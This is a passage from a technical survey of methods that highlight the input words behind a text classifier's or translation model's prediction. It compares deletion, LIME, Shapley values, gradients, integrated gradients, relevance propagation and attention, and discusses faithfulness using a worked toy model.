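# Post-hoc and inherently interpretable methods for highlighting the input words behind a neural prediction

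## Highlights as explanations, and the two ways of producing them

A highlight, also called a rationale, explains one output of a text-processing model by marking the input words that led to it. When a model labels a film review "positive", the highlight might be two adjectives from the review. When a model translates a German sentence into English, the highlight for one English word might be the German word it translates and a neighbouring word that determines its tense.

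Researchers produce highlights in two ways. A post-hoc method computes the highlight afterwards, for a model that wasn't trained to produce one. An inherently interpretable model produces the highlight as part of its own computation and bases its prediction on it. It is hard to establish whether the second way gives a truer picture of what the model did, although it seems intuitively better and has had forceful advocates since at least 2018.

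### What a classifier and a translation model compute

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. For film reviews, the list may have only two classes, positive and negative, so the output is in effect a single number.

A neural translation model makes a whole chain of such predictions. It produces the translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and each choice depends on the source sentence and on everything produced so far. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write this as

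P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the source sentence, y the translation and yₜ its t-th token. Each factor is a classification in its own right, with the model's entire vocabulary as the list of classes. So a translation has no single highlight; every token in it has its own. The words behind a token can also sit on either side. Once the output contains "Los", "Angeles" becomes likely almost regardless of the source sentence. Most earlier work, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, had scored the source words only.

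Both kinds of model first turn each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its base version used 512 numbers per token and a shared English-German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Successive layers transform these vectors, and a final function, the softmax, converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

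Attention is the component that mixes information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every vector it can draw on, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, applied attention to translation and plotted the weights as a grid of source words against translated words. In one of their examples, the English phrase "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", the last word of the English phrase. In another, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the weight for "l'" covers both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the next word. It's easy to see why people started to treat such grids as explanations.

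A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. Here, the output is the predicted probability and the inputs are the numbers in a word's embedding. Gradients are used as explanations on the idea that an input is important if a small change in it causes a big change in the output (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*).

### From scores to highlights

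Most methods produce an attribution rather than a highlight. An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) with one real number per token. Turning these scores into a highlight requires deciding how many tokens to keep and how to select them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, describe the two usual ways to select them, which are to take the K highest-scoring tokens wherever they appear or to take the unbroken span of a given length with the highest total score.

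This step discards information. Scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same one-word highlight as scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, although the first set describes a prediction that hangs on one word and the second describes nothing of the kind. The scores themselves have a limit too, because a list with one number per token has no place for the fact that two tokens matter jointly. Sun gives the case of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. What counts there is that the name "Rodney" occurs in both, and a score on each "Rodney" separately doesn't express the match. (Some methods score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases for this reason, but single-token scores remain the most common form.)

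### Faithful and plausible are different things

People often confuse two qualities of a good highlight, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

They describe a hypothetical system to show how much the two can differ. The system helps people decide whether to trust a model's answers by showing each answer with a heat map over the input text. The map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps that mark content words more convincing, so they trust those answers more and make better decisions. But the marked tokens have no connection with how the model reached its answer. Researchers who measured only how well users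 performed would conclude that these explanations were successful.

Jacovi and Goldberg state two rules for measuring faithfulness. Evaluators should not ask people whether a highlight looks right, because people who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Nor should they score a highlight by its overlap with words that human annotators marked, because the annotators marked what a sensible reader would use, and the model may have used something else. If a classifier relies on a director's name, a faithful highlight should include that name, however odd it looks.

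They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for any method a determined critic will find inputs where the explanation misrepresents the model. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right, though measuring degrees of faithfulness is harder than finding a counterexample. No one can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so the available tests are indirect, mostly based on deleting or keeping the highlighted words. In 2026, Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

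### The two families, and an older division into three

Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained. They may only need to run the model on new inputs or compute gradients through it, so one method can work with many models. Inherently interpretable methods change the model itself. For highlights, the main design is the select-then-predict model, in which a selector picks tokens and a predictor receives only those tokens.

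In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify a method as built-in if its interpretable part lies on the path of the computation, so that changing that part directly changes the output. A selector meets this test because a different selection gives the predictor a different input, whereas a list of deletion scores does not, since editing the scores leaves the model's output unchanged.

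A finer division comes from work in statistics on choosing which variables a model should use. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, sort the methods into wrappers, filters and embedded methods. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, use the same three names for ways of explaining single predictions.

| | Choosing variables for a whole model | Highlighting words for one prediction |
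|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Treat the learning algorithm as a black box: train it on many subsets of variables and compare the results | Treat the trained classifier as a black box: query it on many altered copies of the text (word deletion; LIME, which fits a simple model to the answers) |
| Filter | Score the variables in a separate step, for example by correlation with the outcome, and keep the best | Score the words by gradient or by attention weight, and keep the top few |
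| Embedded | Make selection part of training, for example with a penalty that drives some weights to exactly zero | Make selection part of the prediction (select-then-predict models; sparse attention, whose weights can be exactly zero) |

The correspondence is imperfect. Classical selection discards a variable permanently, whereas a highlight is chosen anew for each text. For example, the word "not" may be irrelevant in one review and decisive in the next. The filter row fits least well, because Guyon and Elisseeff's filters work independently of the predictor, while gradients and attention weights come from the model under study. Treviso and Martins link this row to an older practice of training a linear model once and dropping the variables with small weights. In a linear model, the gradient for a variable is its weight, so ranking words by gradient extends that practice to nonlinear models.

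In this scheme, wrappers and filters are post-hoc and embedded methods are inherently interpretable, but attention can be placed in either group. Attention weights are part of the model, and they pass the test of Gao and colleagues because changing them generally changes the output. Madsen and colleagues accordingly list classic attention among the built-in approaches, while Treviso and Martins put the usual attention highlight among the filters. Both choices are defensible because the first classifies the weights and the second classifies the highlight made from them. Softmax attention gives every token some weight, however small, so the weights alone don't pick out a subset. Someone has to sort them and keep the top five to produce a five-word highlight. The model doesn't make this selection, and its prediction also draws on the remaining words. With sparse attention, the model does select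 words itself, since a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the weighted sum.

A method with built-in highlights can also rely on post-hoc ones. FRESH, one of two select-then-predict models that Chrysostomou and Aletras study, takes attribution scores from an ordinary trained model, keeps the top-scoring tokens, and trains a second classifier on those tokens alone. The selection is post-hoc if one wants to explain the first model's prediction, but built-in if one wants to explain the second's.

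### The argument for building it in

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin is concerned with courts, hospitals and lenders, and mainly argues that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, one could use the explanation and throw the original away. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on one case in ten, and the user has no way to know which.

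Even if a second model reproduces the first model's predictions, it can give a false explanation of how the first model made them. Rudin considers a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. It would then wrongly explain that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is black.

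Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet a model of three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate. This is good evidence for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, where Rudin makes the claim most firmly. It is much weaker evidence for text, where the raw input is a string of tokens and the strongest models are large neural networks, so one has to measure whether selecting words first reduces accuracy there.

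Madsen and colleagues raise two objections to building explanations into the model. The first is that most companies lack the expertise to design custom models, so they use ready-made ones. This explains why post-hoc methods are popular, but it doesn't make them more faithful. The second, stronger objection is that models with built-in explanations usually have only one interpretable part, and the rest is an ordinary neural network. In a select-then-predict model, one knows which words reached the predictor, but the predictor itself may be as opaque as any other classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked, and that such models should face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc methods.

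Rudin's own criticism of image heat maps supports the same conclusion. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Word highlights have the same limitation, whether they come from a post-hoc or an inherently interpretable method.

A newer argument for building interpretability into models concerns training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept that post-hoc methods can succeed on a given model, but argue that nothing in ordinary training guarantees it. Finding what a word contributed requires knowing what the output would be without it, and a standard model has not been trained on texts with words removed. Its output on such a text may be a guess about unfamiliar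 input more than a measure of the missing word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues therefore include such texts in training. They claim a guarantee only for particular, specified questions about the model, and do not claim that a person could understand the whole of it.

### A model small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody knows the correct highlight in advance, which is what makes these disputes so hard to close. An invented model helps, if it is small enough that its whole computation fits on one line. Let the input be the review "superb and moving film". Let the switch a be 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if someone has removed it, and let b do the same for "moving". The model computes a score

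s = −1.5 + 3 · min(1, a + b)

and the probability of "positive" is the logistic function of that score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The words "and" and "film" play no part.

| "superb" (a) | "moving" (b) | Score s | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present (1) | present (1) | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| present (1) | removed (0) | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| removed (0) | present (1) | 1.5 | 0.818 |
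| removed (0) | removed (0) | −1.5 | 0.182 |

The min makes the model an "or", so one word of praise is enough and a second adds nothing. Standard neural networks can compute this function, because for switches that are 0 or 1, min(1, a + b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), and max(0, ·) is one of their usual building blocks. Real reviews often contain this kind of redundancy, since people who like a film tend to say so more than once.

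Most people asked to mark the words that make the review positive would probably mark both adjectives. The model's behaviour is harder to show in a highlight, because in the full review each adjective is sufficient for the prediction and neither is necessary, and an attribution has only one number per word to represent both facts.

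## Scoring words by changing the input: deletion and LIME

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, run the model again and see how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For a text x with predicted class y, the score of a word w is

score(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

Deletion scores a word by how much the predicted probability falls when the word is removed. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and 0.55 without "superb", then "superb" scores 0.35. A negative score means that the model is more confident without the word. Other names for the method include leave-one-out, erasure, occlusion and prediction difference. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, one on the full text and one with each word removed, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

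Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a variant to find out why sentiment classifiers make mistakes. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, whatever the model had predicted, so a negative score marks a word that made the correct label less likely. One of the most negative scores was for "skip" in the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The model had presumably learned to associate "skip" with negative reviews, and it did not account for the rest of the phrase.

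There are several ways to remove a word w from a model's input. One can delete the word and close the gap, set its embedding to zeros, replace it with a special mask token, block the attention paid to it, or average the model's output over plausible substitutes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared these five options on classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used Transformer models. They removed the same random words in each of the five ways and measured accuracy, reasoning that higher accuracy means the input is closer to the data the model was trained on. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and blocked attention. With BERT on sentences from film reviews, zeroing the embedding lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than the mask token did.

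Accuracy measures this only indirectly. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, but a plausible wrong word can mislead a model even in an ordinary sentence. Still, the experiment shows that the effect of removing a word depends a good deal on how one removes it.

### LIME: a simple model fitted to many altered copies

Deletion changes one word at a time, so it can't detect anything that happens only when two words go together. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any classifier, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the public code does with a text:

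1. Represent the text as a row of on/off switches, one for each distinct word.
2. Make altered copies, 5,000 by default. For each copy, draw at random how many words to delete and then which ones. If a chosen word occurs ten times, all ten go.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
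5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches. Its coefficients are the scores of the words.

As a formula, the explanation of x is the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, z an altered copy, z′ its row of switches and πₓ(z) its weight. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity otherwise, which makes an exact solution impractical. They therefore choose the K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those K coefficients by ordinary least squares.

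The weight in step 4 depends only on the share of distinct words missing from the copy. With the default settings, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy missing a tenth of the distinct words, 0.50 to one missing half, and 0.02 to one missing nine tenths.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw that held-out accuracy had not revealed. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but for one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset.

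Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. For a linear classifier, each value is approximately the classifier's weight for the word multiplied by the number that encodes the word in that text. LIME's coefficients are therefore sensible in a case where the right answer is already known, but a linear classifier is quite different from a neural network.

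### Two answers for the same review

In the invented model of the previous section, deleting either adjective alone from "superb and moving film" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.818, while deleting both lowers it to 0.182. Deleting one word at a time therefore gives each adjective a score of 0, the same as "and" and "film".

A linear fit to the four on/off combinations, all with equal weight, gives

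0.341 + 0.318a + 0.318b

and hence a score of 0.318 for each adjective. One can check this without solving any equations. With "superb" present, the probability averages 0.818, and with "superb" absent it averages 0.500 (the mean of 0.818 and 0.182). The coefficient is the difference.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The deletion score of 0 means that removing only "superb" from this review doesn't change the prediction. The model still uses the word, since "superb" is enough to produce the same prediction without the other adjective. The LIME weight of 0.318 is the average amount by which "superb" raises the probability when the other adjective is as likely to be missing as present. It is not the drop caused by deleting "superb" from the full review. LIME's fitted line is a compromise that misses the true probability by 0.159 at each of the four points, and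 it predicts 0.976 for the full review.

LIME, however, gives less weight to copies that lack more words, and this changes the result:

| Weight of the full review | Weight of each copy without one adjective | Weight of the copy without both | Score of each adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the word scores from the linear fit approach those from deletion. The two methods disagree here because they describe regions of different sizes around the same review, and nothing in the model determines which size is right.

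### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replace LIME's weights with ones derived from game theory. Their method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which were devised to divide the winnings of a group of players according to what each contributed. Imagine adding the n words of a text to an empty input one by one and noting how much the output rises with each. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

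φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression yields these values if a copy that keeps k of the n words gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. This version, Kernel SHAP, favours copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, and it forces the fit to be exact for the full text and the empty one. They prove that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores plus the output for the empty input add up to the actual output, absent features score zero, and a word's score can't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. In the toy review, whichever adjective comes first gets the whole rise of about 0.64 and the other gets nothing, so each averages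 0.318. The scores match those of the equally weighted fit, but they now start from 0.182 and add up to 0.818. These are guarantees about how the method divides up the output. They don't ensure that the model's output on a half-empty text is a sensible thing to divide.

### Different runs, different words

A text of 20 distinct words has about a million possible sets of deletions, so LIME and Kernel SHAP work from a random sample of these. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later measurements are less reassuring, though the best of them concerns Kernel SHAP rather than LIME. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) used Kernel SHAP to explain a BERT classifier's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews. They ran it five times on each review, changing only the random seed, and compared the word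 rankings from pairs of runs.

| Altered copies per text | Words shared by the two top fives | Rank correlation | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 3.73 | 0.63 | 123.3 |

With 200 copies, a common choice among researchers, two five-word highlights of the same prediction share about one word. Even with 8,000 copies, which take two minutes on a data-centre GPU, about one word in four differs between the two highlights. Agreement is higher on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs (1.79 shared words with 200 copies and 4.08 with 8,000), and falls as texts get longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can strongly influence a text classifier, and that a small sample easily misses the combinations that matter.

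In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies LIME uses between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts, and 71.5% on long film reviews. The explanations varied less than those from Kernel SHAP, but they still changed when the model and text stayed the same.

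LIME's instability varies from text to text. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For one post about cryptography, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For a post from the atheism and Christianity groups, the chosen words could change between runs, and many of the frequent ones had no obvious connection to the topic. Such words don't by themselves make an explanation wrong, since the classifier may have used them. A user who runs LIME once can't tell whether the chosen words are stable for that text. Repeating the run with another seed is an easy check, though it doubles the computation.

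Computation is a bigger obstacle for models that write text. LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop for the small classifiers of 2016. A large language model may have to generate a whole new answer for each copy, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes 500 or more such answers per explanation as prohibitive. But altering the input is the main option for commercial models that users can reach only through an interface, because their gradients are unavailable. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) reduces the computation by querying the closed model only once. A smaller open model then computes how probable that fixed answer is under each altered input. The scores therefore describe the smaller model, and they apply to the closed one only as far as the two respond alike.

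### The size of the neighbourhood

In the toy review, scores shrank as the neighbourhood did. In real texts, they can also change sign. Mardaoui and Garreau varied the width setting that controls LIME's weights and tracked the coefficient of the word "came" in one document. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. If LIME marks "came" as evidence for the class, that result depends on the width as well as the model.

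Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on artificial numerical data, where the right answer was known. They built the data so that different features decide the outcome in different regions, and trained a model on it. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the data into regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. For one such point, they drew the altered copies from a neighbourhood ten times narrower, and LIME then identified the locally important features. This result favours narrow neighbourhoods, but a narrow enough one brings back the problem with deletion, where two words that can substitute for each other both score zero.

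### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these methods rely on the model's output for texts with missing words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that this output can be strange. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same, so one would expect the important words to be left at the end. To run the model fewer times, they estimated importance from gradients, and they report that this selected the same words as actual deletion.

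Researchers shortened the questions given to a reading-comprehension model and left the passages intact. When they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words of a question remained. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an average of 1.5 words of the second sentence remained. People shown the shortened questions scored 32 on a 100-point measure of answer overlap, against 81 for the full questions. When people had to choose between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, they split roughly evenly.

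With the passage in view, "did" is enough for the model to produce the answer, so the highlight is accurate as a claim about the model. But a person would take it as a claim about how the model read the full question, and it is poor evidence for that. Feng and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the methods, because ordinary training never teaches a network to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the reading model further to be uncertain on reduced questions, the average length of those questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy.

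They also saw the scores change during reduction. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after they removed one supposedly unimportant word. Scores also change in the toy model, where "moving" scores 0 in the full review and about 0.64 once "superb" is removed.

Hase and colleagues give a cleaner argument for why such inputs matter. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token and subtracting the new output from the original. The mask token never occurred in training, so the output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and other chance factors, which therefore affect every score. They propose also training the model on texts with most words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made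 the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also gives up part of the appeal of a post-hoc method, because the method no longer works on any existing model.

Another remedy, used in *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is to keep LIME's switches and regression but have a large language model write new words into the gaps, so that the classifier always receives fluent text. The method needs only 20 altered copies per text, half written to preserve the predicted label and half to overturn it. On film-review sentences, the resulting ranking of words matched human highlights 34% better than LIME's did. That measures plausibility, though, and the design favours it, because the procedure deliberately masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model determines which changes should overturn the label. Some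 of the improvement may therefore reflect what the language model treats as important rather than what the classifier used, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Searching for a small set of words

Instead of scoring words and keeping the top few, one can search directly for a small set that does the job. Li and colleagues already did this in 2016, with a reinforcement-learning program that looks for the fewest words whose removal flips the decision. In the toy review that set is both adjectives, which one-at-a-time deletion misses. (For translation models, a greedy search can add one word at a time until the prediction is recovered.)

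Hase and colleagues compared LIME with search methods, giving each the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Their simple baseline tried random sets of words and kept the best. Random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons on sufficiency, the drop in probability when only the highlighted words remain. Only their own method, which starts from ten random sets and improves each through small changes, consistently beat random search.

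This is a poor result for LIME, but the comparison favours search, which directly optimises the measure used to rank the methods. Search also exploits the odd behaviour that Feng and colleagues found. On a sentence-pair task, ordinary models were slightly more confident with the best sets of words than with the full text. Models trained on texts with missing words were 14 points less confident with the best sets than with the full text. Many of the "sufficient" sets apparently worked only because ordinary models respond erratically to fragments.

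Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, replace trial and error with gradient descent. The classifier stays fixed. Each word gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends its embedding with that of a padding token, the filler that models learn to disregard. The procedure then adjusts the mask values to minimise

−L(kept text) + L(remaining text) + Ω(size) + Ω(smoothness)

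where L is the log-probability of the class. The first term rewards a highlight that suffices for the prediction, and the second rewards leaving no evidence outside it. The last two favour short highlights made of unbroken stretches. In the toy review, the first term and the size penalty alone would keep one adjective, with no reason to prefer either. The second term brings in the other, provided the size penalty is mild, because a remainder that still contains "moving" still gets 0.818.

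They compared the method with others on film reviews, using a BERT classifier:

| Method | Drop when only the highlight is kept (lower is better) | Drop when the highlight is removed (higher is better) | Overlap with human highlights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask optimisation | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.473 |
| Deletion (occlusion) | 0.022 | 0.415 | 0.432 |
| LIME | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.436 |
| Shapley sampling | −0.015 | 0.728 | 0.428 |

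Mask optimisation agrees best with people, as expected of a method that favours whole phrases. Shapley sampling does clearly best on both deletion measures, but Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling scores words by adding them one after another and recording the change in output, which is nearly what those measures compute. Mask optimisation is also slow, taking hundreds of forward passes and gradient computations per text, or two to three minutes for a BERT classifier on modern hardware.

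## Scoring words from inside the model: gradients and attention

Deletion and LIME need only a model's outputs. With access to the model itself, one can also compute gradients or read attention weights, which usually takes far less computation. Computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, and gives a score for every word at once.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

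For a word with embedding xᵢ, the gradient of the output f is a vector ∇ᵢf with one entry for each number in the embedding. There are two common ways to reduce this vector to a single score:

gradient norm = ‖∇ᵢf‖

gradient × input = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

The norm is the length of the gradient and measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the embedding. A length is never negative, so the norm can't separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Gradient times input is a dot product and can have either sign. It estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate.

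In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call the norm of the gradient a measure of sensitivity and the product of the gradient and the input a measure of saliency. The two can rank inputs differently even in a linear model. If s = 4x + y, with x = 0.1 and y = 2, the output is four times as sensitive to x as to y, but x contributes only 0.4 to it and y contributes 2.

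Explaining a translation model's output takes more computation, because every output token has its own gradient. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* that training needs only one backward pass per sentence, whereas explaining a translation of 20 tokens takes 20. The resulting scores cover both the source words and the words already translated.

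In the toy review, "superb and moving film", both scores are zero for both adjectives. The model computes s = −1.5 + 3 · min(1, a + b). With both words present, a + b is 2 and the min has already reached its limit of 1, so a small change to either switch doesn't change s. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this effect, called saturation, with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is then flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only thing that raised the output. The toy model contains this same function, with x = a + b.

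As with deletion, a score of zero doesn't mean that the adjectives played no part. (A confident two-class model also has small gradients because the logistic function flattens near 1, but that shrinks every word's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. Saturation inside the network can change the ranking.)

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

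IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. A word's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding. The method divides up the difference in output between the two ends, and it leaves nothing over, a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

With both adjectives off as the baseline in the toy model, both switches equal t along the straight path, so a + b = 2t. The gradient for each switch is 3 until t reaches ½ and 0 after that. Each adjective therefore gets 3 · ½ = 1.5, and together they account for the full rise in the score from −1.5 to 1.5. The same calculation on the probability instead of the score gives each adjective 0.318, which is also its Shapley value.

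In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Completeness provides a check on this approximation, since the scores should add up to the known difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. In the toy model, 20 points give a total of 2.7 instead of 3, and 100 points give 2.94.

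The baseline matters a great deal, as the toy model shows:

| Baseline (a, b) | Score at the baseline | "superb" | "moving" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): both words absent | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0): the stand-in for "superb" still carries some praise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1): only "superb" absent | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, but each explains a different difference in output. The middle row is the worrying one for text because it is unclear how to represent an absent word. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text model. Bastings and Filippova mention repeated mask tokens as an alternative. If the model favours one class when given the chosen stand-in, the scores will reflect that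 bias without any warning to the user.

The straight path is also a choice. Switching on "superb" first and then "moving" gives 3 to "superb" and 0 to "moving", and the total is still right. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and they argued that no other path does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they prove repaired versions with other sets of axioms. Work on curved paths continues, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

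Even with agreed axioms, some choices remain a matter of taste. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The method has still been useful for finding faults in models. When applied to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, it marked "how many" as evidence for a number, as it should. But it also marked "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer, an accident of the training data.

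### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output value as the total relevance and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the input words. At each layer, a rule divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. If a unit receives 2 from one input and 1 from another, two thirds of its relevance goes to the first. Different kinds of layer need different rules, so each architecture needs a custom backward pass.

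The result can depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. Two small networks that both compute the toy function make this concrete:

A: s = 1.5 − 3 · max(0, 1 − a − b)

B: s = −1.5 + 3 · max(0, a + b) − 3 · max(0, a + b − 1)

One common version of the rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. With both adjectives present, network A's hidden unit is 0, so the constant 1.5 accounts for the whole score and the words get no relevance. In network B, the only positive contribution comes from max(0, a + b), so the relevance of 1.5 passes through that unit and each adjective gets 0.75.

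Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect because they hold that two networks with identical outputs for every input should have identical attributions. This requirement is reasonable for someone who only cares about the input-output function. But if faithfulness concerns how a model reached its output, it is less obvious that explanations must match for two networks that reached the same output differently.

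### Attention weights

Attention weights require no backward pass. Most of the dispute about them concerns a simple classifier in which an encoder, typically an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, turns the words into vectors h₁, …, hₙ. The model predicts the class from their attention-weighted sum, Σ αᵢhᵢ. The usual explanation is a heat map that colours word i according to αᵢ.

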